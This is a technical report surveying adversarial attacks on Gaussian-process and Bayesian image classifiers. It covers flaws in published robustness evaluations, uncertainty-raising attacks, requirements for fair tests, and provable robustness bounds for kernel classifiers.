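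A 2018 paper by Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty could help detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Their code left batch normalisation in training mode, so the detector could pick up differences between the batches of clean, noisy and attacked images. It also clipped pixel values in the noisy images at 1 instead of 255, which made those images nearly identical. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

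Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed an extra training penalty in 2021. Their attack computed its gradient from one randomly chosen network and used a PGD step size of 10,000, although a step is normally smaller than the perturbation budget. Correcting both errors and the double softmax reduced accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%.

### The case for a Bayesian last layer

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion, that making only the final classifier Bayesian gives nearly as much robustness as making every layer Bayesian. If correct, this would favour a Gaussian-process output layer, which also represents uncertainty only at the end of the network.

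They compared an ordinary 16-layer network with both kinds of Bayesian network. For PGD at ε = 0.1 they report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Bayesian classifier only | Bayesian throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 2.4% | 73–77% | 78–79% |
| Satellite images, aircraft or not | 1.8% | 21–25% | 25–28% |

Pang and colleagues made all the adversarial examples on the ordinary network and then tested the Bayesian networks on them. The ordinary network faced a white-box attack, while the Bayesian networks faced only a transfer attack, even in the tests labelled "white-box". The fair comparison would have been a second ordinary network with different starting weights, which might have done just as well. The satellite results are poor even for a transfer attack, since the examples fooled the Bayesian networks at least 70% of the time. The paper is therefore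 not evidence that a Bayesian last layer resists an attacker who knows the model.

### From Bayesian networks to Gaussian-process layers

The results on Bayesian networks do not transfer directly to a GPDNN or SNGP, because the uncertainty comes from a different source. A Bayesian network's uncertainty comes from disagreement between sampled networks, which are not guaranteed to disagree far from the training data. A distance-based layer like the one Liu and colleagues built is meant to become uncertain there.

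An attacker can avoid this protection by moving the features towards another class. A Gaussian-process layer may be easier to attack this way than a Bayesian network, because the attacker has to target only one feature extractor and can compute the mean and variance without sampling noise. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP does not capture the uncertainty between modes, which are very different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. In tests by Feng and colleagues, HMC was the most accurate approximation and its uncertainty estimate was also the hardest to manipulate, which suggests that averaging over whole networks gives some protection that a Gaussian-process layer lacks.

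Feng and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2022 paper, in which Zeng and colleagues attacked uncertainty estimates based on RBF kernels, Gaussian processes and groups of separately trained networks. The attack made the models treat unfamiliar inputs as familiar. Together with the HCLU results, this is good reason to expect a GPDNN to fail under a similar attack, though nobody appears to have measured how large a perturbation the attacker would need.

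### Making a model doubt correct answers

An attacker may prefer to make a model uncertain about images it would otherwise classify correctly. If the system sends uncertain cases to a person, too many of them could overwhelm that person. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) give the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient. They call an attack that raises uncertainty an under-confidence attack, and one that lowers it an over-confidence attack.

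The attacker only needs to run PGD with a target of equal probability, 1/K, for each of the K classes. This target is the same for every input, so the attacker needs no labels. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies the same target to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

A Gaussian-process layer also predicts equal probabilities far from the training data. An attacker can cause this prediction by moving the features away from the training data in almost any direction, whereas causing a confident mistake requires moving the features towards another class. This attack becomes easier as the layer falls back to equal probabilities more reliably.

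Experiments on a small Bayesian network also suggest that raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes both kinds of attack on a network with two layers of ten units. Small perturbations greatly increased the entropy on familiar images. Lowering the entropy on unfamiliar letters was harder, but an L2 budget of 0.5 almost removed the difference in entropy between the two groups.

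Other ways of estimating uncertainty have the same weakness. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes attacks that leave the correct class in the set but add so many others that the set is of little use.

### Adversarial training and the range of uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which protects the predicted label, also protects the uncertainty. For each image, they searched within the perturbation budget for the highest and the lowest predictive entropy. The difference is the uncertainty span, and a narrow span means an attacker can do little to raise or lower the entropy.

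Ledda and colleagues measured the span on 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection, using 8,000 images per dataset and 150 PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.3, the average span at ε = 8/255 was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models. The other model had a span of 0.15, but they consider that figure unreliable because the model's design is known to mask gradients. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and a maximum entropy of 6.9, the spans at ε = 4/255 were between 1.35 and 2.27.

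The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models. The last column is how far the model's average confidence on unaltered images fell short of its accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Average span | Confidence shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy under attack | 71.1% | 0.37 | 27 |
| Narrowest reliable span | 52.5% | 0.34 | 39 |
| Lowest accuracy under attack | 49.3% | 0.82 | 9 |
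| Widest span | 63.9% | 0.92 | 15 |

Accuracy under attack is only loosely related to the width of the span. The model with the narrowest reliable span was also very underconfident to begin with. A model that always gives equal probabilities has a span of zero but is useless, so the span needs to be read together with accuracy and calibration.

Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the two-class case. They show that if the true probability of class A at some input is z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by b, adversarial training leads to a prediction of z − b(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the model predicts 0.82, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. An over-confidence attack therefore starts from a higher entropy and must reduce it by more to reach the same level.

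Ledda and colleagues argue that a model that stops attackers from reaching the decision boundary also keeps under-confidence attacks below the maximum entropy, because entropy is highest at the boundary. But a probability of 0.51 is still on the correct side and has almost the maximum entropy, so resistance to a change of label doesn't guarantee that uncertainty stays low. They acknowledge that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

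They also used the over-confidence attack to hide unfamiliar images among CIFAR-10 images. Before the attack, six models recognised ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. At ε = 8/255, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models and to 0.35 for the one with the widest span. The group's earlier work found that ordinary networks do worse, as small perturbations could make unfamiliar images look more certain than any familiar one. The new experiments did not include ordinary networks, so they don't show how much adversarial training narrowed the span.

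Adversarial training therefore seems to partly protect the uncertainty estimate, while lowering confidence on ordinary images. None of these models had a Gaussian-process layer, and entropy was the only measure of uncertainty. It remains to be tested whether adversarial training would also stop an attacker from controlling the variance of a GPDNN.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

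A hybrid network that rejects uncertain images is a detector of adversarial examples. Such detectors have a poor record, even though detection looks easier than classification because the model only has to flag that something is wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them, including one based on dropout uncertainty. They found that many failed even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

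Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. A detector is robust on an image if it accepts and correctly classifies the original, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2. Given a possibly attacked image x′, the classifier works as follows:

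1. If the detector accepts x′, return its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds if the attacker moved the image by at most ε/2, because the original is then within the search radius and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly too. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

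Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε by rejecting any image that lies within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If computing time is unlimited, a reject option can therefore at most double the perturbation that a defence withstands.

The search in step 2 is far too slow for real images, so the theorem does not give a practical classifier. It is mainly useful for checking claims about how robust detectors are. Tramèr argues that current classifiers are limited more by data than by computation, and the construction needs no extra training data. A detector that implies a far better classifier than any known one has therefore probably been tested only against weak attacks. Of 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied such a classifier. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes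 of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%.

The same check applies to a Gaussian-process hybrid. Suppose someone reported that a hybrid trained only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images either rejected or correctly classified attacked versions of 80% of test images at ε = 8/255. That result would imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. In 2021, the best adversarially trained classifier without extra data reached about 79%. Matching it by changing only the output layer would be a major breakthrough, so it is more likely that the attack was too weak.

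Under Tramèr's definition, every rejected attack is a success for the defence, so a detector could satisfy the definition perfectly even if an attacker could make it reject every image.

### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test of a robustmax or Gaussian-process layer starts with a loss based on the gap between the latent means, which β cannot flatten. *How Wrong Am I?* justifies this choice for two classes by noting that a change in variance alone can never move the prediction across 0.5, so an attacker who wants to change the label only has to move the mean. With more classes, unequal variances can affect which class the model predicts, so each result needs checking against the model's actual prediction.

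Even the latent means become flat far from the inducing points. With an RBF kernel, each inducing point contributes to the gradient in proportion to d·exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in length scales. This is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.001 at four, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to zero beyond about 14. An attacker can avoid this by minimising the distance between the image's features and those of a training image from another class, which gives a useful gradient however far apart they are. Trying every wrong class in turn also avoids the problem in the 2017 experiments, where the gradient led away from the nearest class.

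An attack must compute its gradient through the prediction the system actually makes. If the model samples, as the first version of SNGP does, the attack must average many samples and then differentiate the loss of that average. A robustmax already outputs probabilities, so attack software must not apply a softmax to them.

The attack also needs many steps, several random starting points, and a second stage that lowers the uncertainty while keeping the wrong label, as in PGD+. Where gradients are weak, the attacker can begin with a transfer attack. For example, Feng and colleagues first attacked the cats-and-dogs network with dropout switched off, then reduced the uncertainty of the Bayesian version, and its accuracy fell to 2%. For a GPDNN, the natural starting point is an attack on a softmax layer trained on the same feature extractor.

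High-confidence examples from other networks and a black-box method such as Square Attack then test for gradient masking. Testing a second, separately trained ordinary network on transferred examples shows how much of the resistance to them is unrelated to the Gaussian process. Feng and colleagues also recommend checking for vanishing gradients and increasing the budget until the model fails.

Evaluators should fix the rejection threshold in advance, for example at the value that rejects 5% of unaltered images. They should then report both the share of images for which the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted and the share of correct answers the attacker can have rejected. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses a similar combination on Bayesian networks, with 50-step PGD, PGD+ and an attack that maximises entropy. Running the same tests on an ordinary softmax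 network and an adversarially trained one would show whether the Gaussian process adds anything.

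## Robustness tests and provable bounds for kernel classifiers

A Gaussian process can also classify images directly from their pixels, without a neural network. Tests of such models indicate how much robustness the kernel itself provides, and most of the proofs below concern these models.

The idea that such models might resist attack goes back to the shallow RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues, which made its mistakes under FGSM with very low confidence. The fading response of the network's units kept its confidence low but also made it inaccurate on ordinary images, because the units stop responding to an object after a significant transformation such as a shift.

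### Kernel machines against neural networks

A kernel machine scores an input x by comparing it with every training example x_i:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)

The mean of a Gaussian process has the same form as a kernel machine's output, so tests of kernel machines are also evidence about that mean, but not about the variance, which kernel machines don't compute.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image datasets and three tabular ones. They trained the kernel machines in three ways. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error, kernel logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy, and a support vector machine (SVM) penalises examples that are misclassified or too close to the decision boundary. They used the Gaussian (RBF) kernel and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which decays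 with distance instead of squared distance and so has a sharp peak at each training point.

Yadav and colleagues ran two white-box attacks, 100-step PGD and AutoPGD (the version of PGD in AutoAttack), and reported the lower accuracy. They call AutoPGD "AutoAttack", but they left out AutoAttack's other components. The table gives accuracy for models without adversarial training. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

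| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, ε = 8/255 | KMNIST, ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 28 layers | 93.6% | 0.02% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |
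| SVM, Gaussian | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines were far more robust than the networks. On KMNIST, the WideResNet was still the most accurate at ε = 8/255, and the Laplacian models overtook both networks only under larger perturbations.

The most striking result is for KMNIST at ε = 40/255, or about 0.16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. However, the attack was 2.5 times the largest perturbation used to train these networks, which was 16/255. A LeNet trained at 40/255 would have been a fairer comparison.

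The kernel alone doesn't explain the result either, because ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues give two different figures for the Gaussian SVM, 16.2% and 3.9%.

They also estimated the smallest perturbation that fooled each model on 423 KMNIST images. For the median image, kernel logistic regression withstood nearly twice the perturbation that the adversarially trained networks did.

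The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian logistic regression reached 87.0%, which is 3.6 points below LeNet and 6.6 below the WideResNet. Training took about 30 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the adversarially trained LeNet.

Yadav and colleagues also developed an approximate form of adversarial training for kernel machines, which penalises large gradients at the training points. On KMNIST, the resulting model was 88.4% accurate on clean images and 82.4% at ε = 20/255, but training took about 24 hours.

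The kernel machines' advantage was weaker on other data. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only five pairs of classes. The kernel machines beat a fully connected network on four of the five, by at most four percentage points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and better under L∞ attacks. On the Adult census data, at the smallest attack budget, the fully connected network kept 64.2% accuracy, while kernel ridge regression kept 51.2%.

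### Length scale, smoothness and feature learning

With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks but often lowered clean accuracy. The Gaussian kernel showed no such consistent trend. Rougher kernels were also more robust than smoother ones on three of the four datasets, but there was no clear pattern on the fourth, Fashion-MNIST.

A further experiment is more relevant to hybrid networks because it added feature learning. A recursive feature machine is a kernel machine that learns which directions in the input matter most. After each round of training, it computes a matrix M from the model's average gradients and then measures distances between the transformed inputs √M·x. This is a simple linear feature extractor. On SVHN, with a Gaussian kernel, it had these effects on accuracy:

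| Perturbation budget | Original kernel | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |

Feature learning raised clean accuracy by 20 points but made the model less robust to perturbations of 4/255 and above. With the Laplacian kernel, accuracy under attack fell with more rounds of feature learning, probably because stretching the directions that separate the classes also lets an attacker move an input further along them. A deep feature extractor can also stretch these directions, and far more flexibly.

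### Gradient masking and the choice of loss

Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels slightly at random and measuring the change in the loss. It exposed clear masking in classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features. The table gives accuracy on KMNIST for a model with 50,000 such features:

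| Perturbation budget | White-box PGD | Black-box SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |

Random features for the Laplacian kernel have frequencies drawn from a Cauchy distribution, so some are extremely large. Features with these frequencies oscillate so quickly that the exact gradient at a point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. SPSA is less affected because it compares the loss at two separate points. Random features for the Gaussian kernel, the type used in SNGP, showed no sign of this problem. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, a model with 50,000 Gaussian features kept 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

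For the other models, SPSA was weaker than PGD, which Yadav and colleagues took as confirmation that there was no masking. This is weak evidence because SPSA used only 16 random directions per gradient estimate, or 32 for logistic regression, on images with 784 pixels. They also report no SPSA result for the model that kept 73.4% on KMNIST, although its adversarially trained version passed the check.

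All these attacks used the cross-entropy loss, which gives a poor attack direction when the scores are too small. Ridge regression is prone to this problem. With ten classes and targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, even a perfect output gives the correct class a softmax probability of only 0.23. If an attack has brought one rival level with the correct class at 0.5, that rival has a weight of 0.15 in the gradient, while the eight irrelevant classes have a combined weight of 0.71. Logistic regression can have the opposite problem if its scores are large enough to saturate the softmax. SPSA would then fail too, because it measures changes in the same saturated loss.

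A margin loss like the one in the Carlini–Wagner attack avoids both problems. Using it might lower the reported ten-class accuracies, especially for ridge regression. The two-class comparisons are more reliable, because the cross-entropy gradient always points in the same direction as the margin gradient when there are only two classes. The choice of loss then matters only if the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. In one two-class comparison, on Fashion-MNIST at 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than a fully connected network.

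Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. However, a smooth surface can still be flat. In *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) found that a standard attack that sets pixels to their extreme values often moved images away from all the training data, where the Gaussian process returned to its prior. Searching for the most damaging value of each pixel worked better. Their method also outperformed a Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises the number of altered pixels.

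### Earlier evidence of fragility

Earlier studies were less favourable to kernels. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang, which found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. They also cite a 2017 paper in which Han and Rubinstein made Gaussian SVMs substantially more robust by carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness. The high-confidence attacks described in the previous section succeeded on every input to a Gaussian-process classifier, usually with small changes.

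These results are compatible with the 2026 study, in which the Gaussian SVM kept only 8.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at 20/255, compared with 0.2% for LeNet. Kernel machines can degrade more slowly than ordinary networks and still have adversarial examples close to most images. The training loss, kernel and length scale also made large differences, so a result for one Gaussian-kernel classifier may not apply to another.

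### Exchanging one vulnerability for another

In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) studied how the length scale affects several kinds of attack. For each of eight two-class tasks, they trained one Gaussian-process classifier with a short length scale and one with a long one. On the digits 3 and 8, for example, the classifier with a length scale of 1 had an accuracy of 93.4%, and the one with a length scale of 8 had an accuracy of 97.1%. They then attacked both classifiers with adversarial examples generated using other models.

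The short length scale was better against one-step attacks such as FGSM. These attacks tended to overshoot into regions without data, where a classifier with a short length scale is uncertain and can reject the input. The long length scale was better against optimised attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, which stop near the decision boundary. A short length scale makes that boundary more irregular, so small changes are more likely to cross it.

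The length scale also affected privacy. A short length scale usually made it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular example had been in the training set, except on the two malware tasks. A long one let the attacker estimate the length scale itself more accurately. An attacker who already has the training data can calculate a single length scale exactly from the model's output at two inputs.

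Grosse and colleagues also proved that learning conflicts with a fixed guarantee of security. Suppose a classifier accepts an input only if it lies within a radius ρ of a training example, and no two such regions overlap. Any change that moves an input from one class's region to another's is then large enough to count as a real change of class. A Gaussian process behaves this way if the kernel gives zero similarity between every pair of training examples, but such a model has only memorised separate points. Once examples influence each other's surroundings, the model also classifies inputs outside the protected regions. The guarantee doesn't cover those inputs, though the proof doesn't establish that an attack there will succeed.

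### How many inputs an attacker must change

A useful guarantee must therefore apply to a model that generalises. Smith and colleagues proved one against attackers who can change a few inputs by any amount, such as the pixels under a sticker on a road sign. Their method gives a lower bound on the number of inputs an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. The bound holds for every possible starting point, not just particular test images.

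The main version assumes two classes, an RBF kernel, trusted training data and inputs with a known minimum and maximum. It counts a prediction as confident if the latent mean is beyond the 5th or 95th percentile of the values on the training data. The distance between those percentiles is the threshold t. The proof then works as follows:

1. Pick one input dimension, such as a pixel. For each training point, find the largest increase in its contribution to the mean that a change in that pixel could cause.
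2. An RBF kernel is a product of one factor per dimension, so the total increase is at most a weighted sum of kernels over the remaining dimensions.
3. Find an upper limit on that sum by evaluating it on a grid and adding a margin for peaks between the grid points. If there are too many dimensions for a grid, project the training points onto a few directions first. Projection can only bring points closer together, which never lowers a sum of positive kernels.
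4. Repeat for every pixel and in both directions, sort the limits, and add up the largest ones until the total reaches t.

Step 3 requires positive weights, so the method first replaces each negative kernel and a nearby positive one with a single positive kernel at least as large as their sum. It also divides each pixel's range into slices to tighten the result. The computation grows with the number of dimensions and with the square of the number of slices.

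In an artificial problem with eight inputs, t was 0.321 and changing a single input could shift the mean by at most 0.220, so an attacker had to change at least two inputs. A direct search found a single-input change that shifted the mean by 0.144, so the true maximum for one input lay between 0.144 and 0.220.

For a classifier that separated the digits 0 and 1, with 475 usable pixels and a length scale of 10, the method guaranteed that a confident misclassification would require changing at least 76 pixels. This classifier was 100% accurate on its test images. For another classifier on the same task, with a length scale of 4, the guaranteed minimum was only three pixels, and Smith and colleagues found an attack that needed five.

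The guarantee often weakens as the model becomes more complex. The table gives results for a credit-approval dataset with 14 inputs:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Threshold t | Limit on the change from one input | Inputs an attacker must change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | At least 2 | 208 s |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | At least 2 | 335 s |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | At least 1 | 477 s |
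| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.8 | At least 1 | 717 s |

With six or more inducing points, the guarantee was only that an attack must change at least one input, which is true of any attack. A search over five million pairs of points found that changing one input was enough in those cases. By comparison, Bradshaw and colleagues used 80 to 100 inducing points. More points don't always weaken the guarantee, though. On a harder digit task, it reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points.

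A guarantee that covers changes to fewer than 76 pixels is also little help against the attacks in the rest of this report, which change nearly every pixel slightly. It does not cover an attack that changes all 475 pixels, however small each change is.

Smith and colleagues extended the method to the exponential kernel, which is the same as the Laplacian. On a small digit task, the limit on the change from one pixel was 5.74 with this kernel, against a threshold of 3.18, and 1.88 with the RBF kernel, against a threshold of 2.44. Only the RBF model was therefore guaranteed to require an attack to change at least two pixels. This appears to conflict with the 2026 study, where the Laplacian kernel often did better. One possible explanation is that the attacks differ, since the Laplacian's steep peaks may allow a large jump from one heavily altered pixel without making the model more sensitive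 to small changes in all pixels. The limit for the Laplacian is also looser, because the method approximates that kernel with a sum of seven RBF kernels.

### Guarantees around a single input

A guarantee can cover small changes to every pixel if it applies only near one input. Blaas, Patane and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2020) by computing upper and lower limits on the classifier's output over a chosen region, such as all images within ε of a test image. In a two-class problem, if the lower limit for the correct class is above one half, no attack within that region can change the prediction.

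The method relies on branch and bound. It calculates a rough limit for the whole region and, if that is inconclusive, splits the region and calculates tighter limits for the parts. The earlier example with one training point each for classes A and B, four length scales apart, illustrates the process. The latent mean is 2 at A's point and −2 at B's, and positive values mean A. Suppose an input lies one length scale from A's point, on the side facing away from B, and an attacker can move it up to 2.5 length scales in either direction along the line. Combining the smallest possible contribution from A's point with the largest from B's gives these lower limits on the mean:

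| Region | Smallest contribution from A | Largest contribution from B | Lower limit on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.004 | −0.088 | −0.084 |
| Half further from B | 0.004 | −0.00001 | 0.004 |
| Half nearer B | 0.649 | −0.088 | 0.561 |

The limit for the whole range is negative, so it proves nothing. After one split, both limits are positive, which proves that the prediction is A throughout the range.

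The drawback is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Splitting the range of every pixel of a 784-pixel image once would create 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, regions. A good algorithm splits only where necessary, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case. Smith and colleagues note that this approach gives no guarantee for the whole input space, because it has to run separately for each test input.

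A related 2019 method by Cardelli, Patane and colleagues also applies to the region around a test input. It gives an upper bound on the probability that some point in that region has a significantly different prediction from the test input.

### A bound on the probability of misclassification

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, avoid splitting regions by reducing the problem to two training points: x₁, the point under attack, and x₂, the nearest point of the other class. They use Gaussian-process regression with labels of +1 and −1, and classify an input by the sign of one random draw from the predicted distribution. If all the other training points together change the predicted mean by at most a small amount, and the mean at the attacked input is still on the correct side of zero, the probability of misclassification is less than Φ(−μ/σ).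 μ is the mean predicted from x₁ and x₂ alone, minus that small amount, and σ is the corresponding standard deviation. Both are calculated at the worst input that is as similar to x₁ as the attacked input is.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are four length scales apart, the prior variance is 1 and the other points have no influence. If the attacker moves x₁ half a length scale towards x₂, μ is 0.88, σ is 0.47 and the bound is 3%. The bound rises to 23% after a full length scale and 50% at the midpoint. Computing each bound takes only a few operations once x₂ is known, but finding x₂ can be slow for a large training set.

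The theorem loses much of its value by assuming that the mean stays on the correct side. With two classes, a classifier that picks the more probable one makes no mistake while that assumption holds, so a useful guarantee would have to prove it. The theorem instead limits how much confidence the model can lose before the prediction changes.

Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, two classes at a time, with 500 training images per class. They moved images by a Euclidean distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class. Even when they set the influence of all other training points to zero, the bound held for 98.98% to 99.99% of the images, depending on the kernel settings.

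Those settings made the assumption unusually easy to satisfy. The longest length scale was equivalent to 5, and the nearest image of the other class was on average 89.7 away, or about 18 length scales. At that distance, the correlation between two images is about 10⁻⁷⁰. If new photographs are similarly far from the training images, the model would return to its prior on nearly all of them. This is close to the case in which Grosse and colleagues proved that a Gaussian process only memorises its training data.

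### A proof about gradients

In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) studied infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes. They assumed that the network fits the data perfectly and that all real data lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace of the input space. Under these assumptions, they proved that for every network that fits the data, another fits equally well but has the opposite loss gradient in directions leading out of that subspace, so these gradients average to zero over all such networks.

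An attacker who follows the average gradient therefore gets no useful direction, even if each individual network is vulnerable. But this only rules out attacks that rely on that gradient. Adversarial examples may still exist, in which case the zero gradient would be gradient masking. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that their trained networks resisted gradient-free attacks, but this is an experimental finding, not part of the proof. Feng and colleagues found that the robustness reported in related work by Carbone, Bortolussi and others depended on errors in the attack code.

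### Why the bounds stop at the feature extractor

The guarantees for pixel-based classifiers do not automatically apply to a hybrid network, because its kernel compares features. Altering one pixel changes one coordinate of the kernel's input in the method of Smith and colleagues, but it can change all 100 features in a GPDNN. Branch and bound would therefore first need limits on the features that an attacker can reach. The two-point assumption of Maeshima and Otsuka also becomes implausible, because a good feature extractor places thousands of training images of a class close together, where they all influence the prediction.

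A guarantee for a hybrid therefore needs a limit on how far the extractor can stretch distances. The Gaussian-process layer's part is straightforward. With an RBF kernel and inducing points, a standard inequality limits how much the mean for one class can differ between two feature vectors:

|μ(h) − μ(h′)| ≤ √(mᵀK_Z⁻¹m) · σ_f‖h − h′‖/ℓ

The quantity under the root also appears in the KL term of the training objective, so training already discourages large values. The extractor contributes L, the upper limit on stretching described earlier.

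In the example with training points for A and B, now in feature space, the root is 2.83 and σ_f is 1. The mean at A's point is 2, so the prediction cannot change until the features have moved at least 2/2.83 ≈ 0.71 length scales. The boundary is actually 2 length scales away, so the limit is conservative but useful. With ℓ = 2, the safe distance is 1.41 units.

The common CIFAR-10 budget allows a perturbation of length 1.7. Guaranteeing safety at that budget would require L below 0.83, so the extractor would have to shrink every distance. The twelve-block residual network discussed earlier, with α = 0.5, has a worst-case L of 130, which guarantees safety only for perturbations up to length 0.011, or about a twentieth of a brightness level per pixel. SNGP's looser bound gives a far weaker guarantee, and the GPDNN has no such bound.
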